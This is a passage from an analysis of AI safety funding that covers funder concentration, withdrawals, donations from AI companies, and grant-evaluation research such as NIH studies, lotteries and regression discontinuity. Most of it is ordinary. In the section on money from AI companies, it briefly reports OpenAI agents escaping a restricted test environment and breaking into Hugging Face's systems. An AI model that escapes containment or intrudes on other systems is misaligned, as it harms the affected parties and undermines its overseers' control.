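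FAR.AI's funding is less diversified than it looks. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* credited a "diverse group" that included Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* (2026) records a single grant of $28.7 million over three years from Coefficient Giving. If the commitments came to exactly $30 million and included all of that grant, Coefficient Giving's share was about 96%, and FAR.AI had five or more funders but an effective number of funders of about 1.1. The total was a little over $30 million, so the actual share was a little lower.

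Someone using tax records alone would have reached a very different answer. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which compiles them, lists $15.4 million in grants to FAR.AI for 2025. Only $676,000 of that, or 4%, is listed under Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient Giving. Another $14.4 million is listed under the National Philanthropic Trust, which manages charitable accounts for other people, and the listing doesn't identify whose money it was.

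BlueDot Impact trains people in AI safety and now also makes grants. It has raised $71 million, including $25.6 million over three years from Coefficient Giving. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving also gave BlueDot its programme for people changing careers, along with a further grant to support it. Some of the money BlueDot grants is probably Coefficient Giving's, so a newcomer who gets a first grant from BlueDot and a second from Coefficient Giving may appear to have more independent funding than they do.

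### Why university labs are different

A professor whose only alignment grant ends still has a job, because the university pays most of the professor's salary. The grant usually pays for students, postdocs and computing. A nonprofit in the same position has to lay people off or close.

Some academics also have several funders. Ohio State's *Event Recap* reports that Huan Sun shares a $500,000 Schmidt Sciences grant with colleagues Yu Su and Zhiqiang Lin. Sun also won two grants from Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. If one funder left, Sun could scale back the lab's safety work rather than end it.

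A lab can have many funders while its alignment work has only one. Suppose a lab receives $400,000 a year from each of two agencies for work on robots, and $200,000 from an alignment funder. The lab's effective number of funders is 2.8, but the figure for its alignment research is 1. When the alignment grant ends, the lab will survive and the professor may assign the students to robots. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* (2026) records a $1.65 million grant for AI safety and computational complexity theory, which has long been studied outside alignment. The theorists could easily go back to it.

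This safety net protects the professor more than anyone else in the lab. A postdoc on a two-year alignment grant is about as exposed as an employee of a small nonprofit, and needs a new job when the grant ends even if the lab is doing well.

### When a funder stops paying

The worst case so far began in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its Future Fund had promised grants to many AI safety organisations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes nonprofits that had counted on that money and were left without it. Some also faced demands to return grants they had already received.

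After FTX collapsed, other funds had to be more careful, and the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard that winter. In *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, the managers said they were unsure of their future funding and had put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants they would otherwise have made. One commenter had spoken to an applicant who knew nothing about the delay, so the collapse could have hurt applicants who had never dealt with FTX and didn't know the cause.

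No large funder has failed in the same way since, but several have changed course. OpenAI closed the team behind its grants, the UK institute put off its second round, and Coefficient Giving shut its forecasting fund just after applicants had sent in their proposals. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found that the money seemed never to have materialised and that the foundation had removed mention of it from its website.

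Funders can also withdraw support from an individual researcher. On 3 October 2026, three days after announcing its awards, the Survival and Flourishing Fund cancelled a recommended grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It cited public statements that it found "objectionable" and contrary to its values. Wentworth kept an earlier speculation grant but lost the rest.

How much a group suffers when a funder withdraws depends on its savings as well as on how many other funders it has. In 2024 donations to Redwood fell from $9.4 million to $9,659, though its funders hadn't necessarily withdrawn, since it may have been spending earlier grants. Its spending fell from $12.6 million to $2.9 million, which may be partly because it no longer ran Constellation, a shared office for AI safety groups. It ended the year with net assets of $6.5 million, enough to cover more than two years of spending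 at its 2024 rate.

METR, which evaluates the dangers of AI models, had smaller reserves. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows net assets of $5.4 million at the end of 2024 and annual spending of $8.2 million, so it could have lasted about eight months without new income. Donations made up 99.7% of its revenue, and the tax return does not break them down by donor.

Most open calls offer project grants, which do little to help a new nonprofit build savings like Redwood's. General support helps much more, because an organisation can save some of it.

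### One large funder or several?

In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, compared Coefficient Giving's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. Lewars's test is whether another funder could replace a group's main funder if it left. Most AI safety nonprofits with budgets in the tens of millions fail that test. Lewars also argued that one organisation will struggle to judge $100 million grants and $100,000 grants equally well, because they need different timetables and amounts of checking.

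Dependence can narrow what groups choose to study. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Coefficient Giving itself provided better evidence in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), where it admitted that it had been slow to see how much more useful technical safety research was becoming. It was glad that the smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been funding such research in the meantime. If the smaller fund had followed Coefficient Giving's lead, those projects might have had to wait.

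There is less evidence that dependence silences critics, partly because people who keep quiet leave no record. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and campaigns for a halt to AI development, accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving could also have turned the group down because it thought protests would not work. Elmore found money elsewhere in 2023, when Lightspeed Grants recommended $88,900 of Tallinn's money for Elmore's campaign. Tallinn favours restrictions on AI, so a second funder with different views helped a critic keep working.

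A second funder has its own limits, however. In 2026 the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process said it did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, and it held back some grants its evaluators had recommended. It asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. One of the organisations was FAR.AI, which the fund has supported. The organisations had no veto, but an applicant who had criticised FAR.AI might still have found the arrangement uncomfortable.

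A single large funder has advantages. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026, more than it had in all of 2025. FAR.AI and BlueDot each got three years of funding, long enough to offer people proper jobs. Lewars conceded that new foundations would make worse grants at first, would compete for the same few experienced grantmakers and might accidentally fund the same project twice.

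Lewars took most seriously an objection known as the unilateralist's curse. When many funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs to convince only the most optimistic of them. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a particular harmful project, and they judge it independently. With one funder the chance that somebody backs it is 5%, but with five it is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

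By the same arithmetic, a good project is more likely to be funded when there are several funders. If each of five funders independently has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that all five do is only about 0.2% ($0.3^5$). Real funders share contacts and opinions, so both effects are smaller in practice.

Whether it is worse to fund a bad project or reject a good one depends on the work. A bad grant for research on dangerous viruses could do great harm, so there is a good case for letting other funders object. Most bad alignment grants waste some money and a researcher's time, while a rejected idea may never be considered again. Alignment research is therefore probably better served by several funders than by one, even if each is a little less expert. Lewars proposed having fewer than fifteen large funders that share information, and disclosed running a small fund and an advisory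 business that would benefit from such a change.

Coefficient Giving largely agrees that the field needs more funders. Many of its top grantees want less than half of their money from any single source, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has sometimes offered formal matching grants for this reason. It also estimated that it could usually direct outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. Good Ventures chooses not to make some of these grants, such as those to certain conservative policy groups.

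### New donors in 2026

Funding for the field is less concentrated in Manifund's forecasts for 2026, which total about $1.85 billion. Coefficient Giving's share falls to 54%, even though its own giving more than doubles to $1 billion, and the effective number of funders rises from 1.8 to 3.0.

Much of that improvement depends on an uncertain $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62% and the effective number would be 2.4. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people as well as the safety of AI models. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients, and AI safety researchers had no way to apply.

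The OpenAI Foundation has experience running open calls. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reported that nearly 3,000 community organisations had applied to a $50 million programme, and that 208 of them shared $40.5 million in the first wave of grants. The foundation has also hired Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grants at Schmidt Sciences until July 2026, which may help it start a programme for alignment researchers. For now, Schmidt Sciences, one of the few funders that already had such a programme, has lost an experienced grantmaker and has not named a successor.

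Other donors are smaller but easier to rely on as separate sources of money. In September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund that accepts applications at any time and aims to reply within 21 days. The Astralis Foundation, which hopes to raise about $100 million in 2026, pools money from more than a dozen donors and says that none of them dominates. It does not accept unsolicited requests, though, so it has to notice a new group before it can fund it. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that most of the big funders had been around for years, and that the growing attention to AI had not yet brought in many large new donors.

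The largest new source of funding could be Anthropic's staff. All seven of its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the pledges were worth $37.8 billion. By June the valuation was $965 billion, according to 2 News' *Philanthropy Anthropic*. If the founders' stakes had stayed the same, the pledges would have been worth about $96 billion. The founders can't spend most of this until they sell shares, nobody can force them to keep a pledge, and much of the money may go to global health.

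### Money from AI companies

A donation from an AI company or its staff is a bigger problem for groups that evaluate that company's models. An organisation that checks whether OpenAI's models are dangerous needs people to trust it when it reports that a model is safe, whereas an economist with an OpenAI-funded grant to study incentives can publish the same theorem whoever funds the work.

Anthropic's safety policy recommends reviews by outside organizations with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the policy's development, pointed out that the company's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do those reviews.

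Groups differ on taking money from AI companies and their employees. METR takes no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, according to its *Why donate?*, and Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR had never accepted payment from those companies for running evaluations. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, takes money from large AI developers. FAR.AI limits revenue from for-profit developers to 10% of its total, as *We are committed to transparency* explains, and keeps the right to publish results that contain no confidential information. It has no such limit for philanthropic funders, and Coefficient Giving's grant far exceeds 10% of FAR.AI's income.

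Refusing money from AI companies can leave an organisation more dependent on philanthropists. METR has to hire people who understand how the newest models work, and Barnes noted that this means competing with the companies for staff. It has to fund those salaries from a smaller group of donors.

An evaluator is usually better off depending on one independent funder than on the AI companies it evaluates. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which doesn't sell AI models and had no obvious reason to want a mild report. But OpenAI controlled the investigators' access to its premises, so independent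 funding alone doesn't make an evaluator fully independent.

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it said that by default it would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The aim is to keep its AI policy grants from affecting the value of something it owns.

The new AI fortunes will make this separation harder. TNW pointed out that if nonprofits come to rely on donors with shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI companies, perhaps just when those companies were cutting corners to survive. The effective number of funders does not measure this risk. If Anthropic's seven co-founders each set up a foundation and gave equally to the same nonprofit, its effective number of funders would be seven, even though all seven relied on one company's share price.

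## What controlled studies of research grants show

No alignment funder is known to have compared its grantees with a control group of similar applicants who received no grant. Researchers have made such comparisons in other sciences, often at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. NIH receives enough applications for these studies to detect fairly small differences. An alignment call has at most a few dozen winners, and its reviewers may disagree about which problems matter, so some of these results apply to alignment better than others.

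### Would other reviewers have picked other winners?

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues reproduced NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality in either their scores or their written comments. An application's result depended more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

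According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, NIH had eventually funded every application in the study, some at once and others after revision. Reviewers therefore had the hard task of telling excellent proposals from good ones, and they might have agreed more about bad ones. But in another experiment, scientists also agreed very little when 412 of them scored 48 NIH proposals, half of which had gone unfunded.

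Discussion made reviewers on the same panel agree more, but not reviewers on different panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

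Choosing reviewers more carefully may not help much either. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, and most had small effects on disagreement.

These findings probably apply to alignment at least as strongly. Different staff at the UK AI Security Institute would surely have chosen a somewhat different shortlist for the Alignment Project from the same short forms, so a rejection at that stage is weak evidence that an idea was bad.

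### One keen supporter or a lottery

The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund designed their processes to favour projects that at least one person strongly supports. Some science funders go further and give each reviewer a "golden ticket", which guarantees money for one proposal whatever the other reviewers think. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the reasoning behind this on 10,625 papers that a large machine learning conference had rejected.

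Wang compared several ways to choose additional papers the conference could have accepted, equal to 10% of the number it did accept, and looked at how often other researchers later cited them. Papers with the best average scores ranked 7.75 points higher than those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, on a scale from 0 (least cited) to 100 (most cited). Choosing papers with one enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a lottery.

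The papers' subject is unusually close to alignment, but Wang studied finished papers rather than proposals and could trace citations for only about 70% of them. Average citations are also a poor measure of rare, very large successes, which the Long-Term Future Fund gave as its reason for backing a manager who is keen on a grant. The fund's managers could test this reasoning by comparing the results of grants that split the vote with those of grants they all mildly liked.

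If reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals, a funder can have them screen out the weak ones and then choose among the rest by lottery. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy among the funders that have done this. It also notes the drawback that a clearly stronger proposal can lose to a weaker one once both have passed the threshold.

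The British Academy began drawing lots in 2022 for research grants of up to £10,000, partly to reduce its assessors' work. Thomas, Barnett and Emond found that more people applied afterwards, with the largest rise among Asian and British Asian researchers (*Did the switch to using partial randomisation ... change the characteristics of applicants?*). Rejected applicants were also more accepting of the result, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

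This compares applicants before and after the change, so something else may have caused part of the rise, and it doesn't show whether the research got better. Still, a lottery might attract people who assume that alignment money goes to insiders. It would suit small grants best, since few funders would want to award $5 million by lottery.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

*The Elasticity of Science*, by the economist Kyle Myers (2020), is the study most directly relevant to calls for newcomers. It examines the NIH's "requests for applications", which set money aside for chosen topics. NIH staff told Myers that they often use these requests to fill gaps where the NIH has no active grants, much as alignment funders hope to do with their calls.

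Myers used the wording of each request and of scientists' earlier papers to measure how far a scientist would have to move from past work. Myers then estimated how scientists weighed that distance against the money available and the number of likely competitors. Getting a scientist to move one standard deviation further from past work took about four times as much funding. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year.

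One standard deviation is a small change of topic. In an example from Myers, a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys could next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys or, one standard deviation further away, a vaccine in monkeys for a relative of HIV. It takes the fourfold increase to bring about a change of that size. Moving from statistics or physics to alignment is a much larger change.

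At first sight, the Alignment Project seems to contradict this. It funded about 7.5% of applications, so a £300,000 grant was worth only £22,500 on average to someone deciding whether to apply:

$$0.075 \times £300{,}000 = £22{,}500$$

The Alignment Project still received more than 800 applications, partly because its first-stage form took far less work than an NIH application. Many applicants also probably proposed work close to what they had done before. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that similarity to past work influenced NIH applicants far more than money did. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The Alignment Project's known winners fit this pattern, including a statistician who will apply methods for rare events to language models and economists who will apply their own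 theory of incentives.

The exact price of getting a researcher to change subject is unlikely to be the same for alignment. A biologist who changes subject may need instruments that cost more than $100,000 each, while an economic theorist needs very little. Many academics also became curious about AI after ChatGPT appeared, without any grant. But similarity to a researcher's existing work should still matter more than the size of the award in most fields. This suggests that a funder can attract more newcomers by asking for work closer to what they already do than by offering more money. Organising the call by academic discipline, as the UK institute did, is a cheap way to do this.

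It is less certain that scientists stay in their new subject. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, wrote in a summary of Myers's working paper that many returned to their main interests when the award ended. The abstract of the published paper does not mention this, but it suggests that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the grants' extra cost.

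Newcomers may also do worse work at first. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes research showing that the further scientists move from their past work, the worse their papers do. The same was true of scientists who switched to Covid-19 research. The effect was equally large for younger and older researchers, so the cause is probably the difficulty of learning a new field more than a lack of reputation in it. An alignment funder that judges newcomers by their first paper may give up on them too soon. The monthly conversations that the UK institute offered its grantees could reduce the effect, though nobody has tested this.

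### Just above and just below the line

A simple comparison of winners with losers exaggerates a grant's effect, because funders try to pick the better researchers. Suppose a funder scores proposals out of 100 and funds those with at least 70. If the winners publish 12 papers each over the next five years and the losers publish 6 each, the winners might have published more even without the grant.

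Economists therefore compare people who scored 70 or 71 with people who scored 68 or 69, since one harsh reviewer could have moved someone from one group to the other. Say that those just above the line publish 8.8 papers each and those just below it publish 8. The funder also makes exceptions, so 90% of the people just above the line get money, as do 10% of those just below. The effect of a grant is the difference in papers divided by the difference in the chance of funding:

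$$\frac{8.8 - 8.0}{0.9 - 0.1} = 1$$

Each grant produces one extra paper, whereas the simple comparison suggested six. The method, called regression discontinuity, works only if applicants can't control which side of the funding cutoff they fall on. It also doesn't measure the effect of grants on the strongest applicants, who were never close to losing.

Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), were the first to apply this method to research grants. They found that an NIH grant led to only about one more publication over five years. The true effect is probably larger, because some unsuccessful applicants will have found other funding that Jacob and Lefgren could not fully observe.

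Other studies differ on the size of the effect. Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, studied the teams behind 1,263 proposals that reached the second round of New Zealand's Marsden Fund. They adjusted for proposal quality using the fund's own evaluations. Grants increased both papers and citations, according to Te Pūnaha Matatini, a New Zealand research centre.

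A lottery allows a cleaner test, because only luck separates the winners from the losers. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 researchers whose proposals had passed peer review and entered a draw at another New Zealand funder. After nearly four years, the winners had published 5% fewer papers than the losers, but the margin of error ran from 33% fewer to 39% more. Philip Clarke, who worked on the study, called the results "inconclusive", according to HERC, the Oxford health economics centre involved in it. A single trial of this size would probably be inconclusive for an alignment funder too.

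Counting papers is also a poor way to judge an alignment call. If a professor would have published ten papers on statistics and instead publishes nine on alignment, the count goes down even though the grant did what the funder wanted. The near-miss method would still work if it were used to measure whether researchers changed subject.

### Do near-misses come back stronger?

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, used the same method to study young scientists who applied to NIH between 1990 and 2005. They compared 561 who narrowly won a grant, worth an average of $1.3 million over five years, with 623 who narrowly missed. The two groups had looked similar beforehand on ten measures, including publications and citations.

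A near miss made a scientist about 13 percentage points more likely to disappear permanently from the NIH system. Among those who stayed, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers in the first five years were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. This may be because only the most determined near-miss scientists stayed. To check, Wang and colleagues removed enough of the weaker winners to make the two groups' dropout rates equal, and the near-miss group still did better.

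There is good reason to doubt that rejection itself helped. Records from six funders in Europe and Canada show the same pattern among narrow losers who reapplied, but not among all narrow losers. Rejected scientists may reapply mainly when their research is going well, while winners reapply either way. If so, the losers who reapply will look stronger even if rejection did not help them.

The harm to people who leave is easier to believe. The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding* describes a study of young Dutch scientists, in which those who narrowly missed a grant later won less funding than narrow winners, partly because they applied less often. This should worry alignment funders, because an economist rejected by an alignment call can go back to economics, while a biologist who gives up on NIH has lost their main source of money. Funders could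 invite the best rejected applicants to reapply, but the UK institute had not run a second round by late 2026.

### Speed and patience

In 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen and two colleagues started Fast Grants to fund urgent research on Covid-19. They offered grants of $10,000 to $500,000 and aimed to decide on applications within 48 hours, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. RealKM (2021) reported that the organisers expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 in a week. They made more than 260 grants that year.

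In a later survey, 64% of recipients told the organisers that their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) gave the example of a saliva test for Covid-19 developed at Yale. The researchers could not get money in time from their own school of public health, although Yale had an endowment of more than $30 billion.

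These answers are impressive, but grateful recipients gave them to their funder, and nobody asked the rejected applicants what happened to their projects. If half of those projects went ahead anyway, the 64% would be hard to believe. Fast Grants also accepted only lab leaders who were already working on Covid-19. Its experience is a good reason to pay established alignment researchers quickly, but it provides little evidence about recruiting newcomers, who may need time to learn the subject before they can write a sensible proposal.

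There is better evidence for long-term funding that tolerates early failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded this way by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American philanthropy, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary NIH grants. The institute's scientists produced more highly influential papers. *Off the beaten path*, a study of why researchers enter new fields, cites this result as evidence that such funding encourages new lines of work.

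The institute chose its scientists carefully, however, so they may have had promise that their earlier records didn't show. They were also already leading scientists. A tenured economist might use seven years of freedom to explore alignment, or might drift back to economics. Another reason for alignment funders to make shorter grants is that AI may have changed completely by the time a long project ends. Funding a person for several years and letting them change projects would address that problem better than a long grant for one fixed plan.

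Short grants, which most alignment calls offer, also leave funding gaps. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, a study described by the Good Science Project, examined students, postdocs and other lab staff whose NIH grant was renewed at least 30 days late. It concluded that such gaps lead to a loss of scientific talent.

### A study of the 41 who nearly won

The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted but did not fund 41 teams for the Alignment Project. These teams could be the control group that the field lacks. They had passed the same first review as the 60 winners and, under the institute's guidance, had the same four weeks with a Research Sponsor. Comparing the two groups would show what the money and later support added.

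The two groups may also be fairly similar in quality, since some teams probably lost only because the institute was short of money. In 2009, one NIH institute used extra money to fund 165 projects below its usual funding line. According to Haining Wang, these projects did not clearly receive fewer citations per dollar than 458 projects above the line.

The Marsden study is a good model for the UK institute. The institute would start with the panel's scores and a record of the alignment work each team had done before applying. One year and three years after the decision, it would ask both funded and unfunded teams whether the proposed project went ahead, how many people the leader supervised on alignment, and who paid for the work. Outside experts could judge the research without knowing which teams had won grants.

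Records from before the decision matter because interest in alignment is growing anyway. Suppose alignment rises from 10% to 40% of the winners' papers, and from 10% to 25% of the losers'. The grants' effect is the difference between the two increases:

$$(40 - 10) - (25 - 10) = 15 \text{ percentage points}$$

Without the losers, the institute might claim credit for all 30 points.

Some rejected teams will have found money elsewhere. The institute should still count them as rejected and adjust for the outside funding as in the near-miss example, because moving them to the funded group would leave only the least successful teams in the control group. The institute would also need to know why each team was rejected. A partner such as CIFAR may have chosen a project partly because it was in Canada, and the comparison should allow for that.

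The main weakness is the small number of teams. If 70% of the 60 winners and 50% of the 41 losers were still working on alignment after three years, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 19 points. The study could detect a large effect but would probably miss a modest one. Comparing only the 20 teams just above the funding line with the 20 just below it would make the groups more alike but widen the margin to about 30 points.

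A future call could do better by awarding some of its grants by lottery. With 101 good proposals and 60 grants, a funder could fund the best 40, reject the weakest 20, and choose 20 of the remaining 41 at random. If several funders did this and combined about 200 such cases, the margin of error would fall to roughly 14 points. The quality of selection would suffer little, since reviewers have trouble ranking proposals in the middle.

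Only the institute can do the work for the 2025 round, because it does not appear to have published the names of the 41 teams. Starting now would be easiest, while applicants still remember their plans and before the winners' first grants run out.
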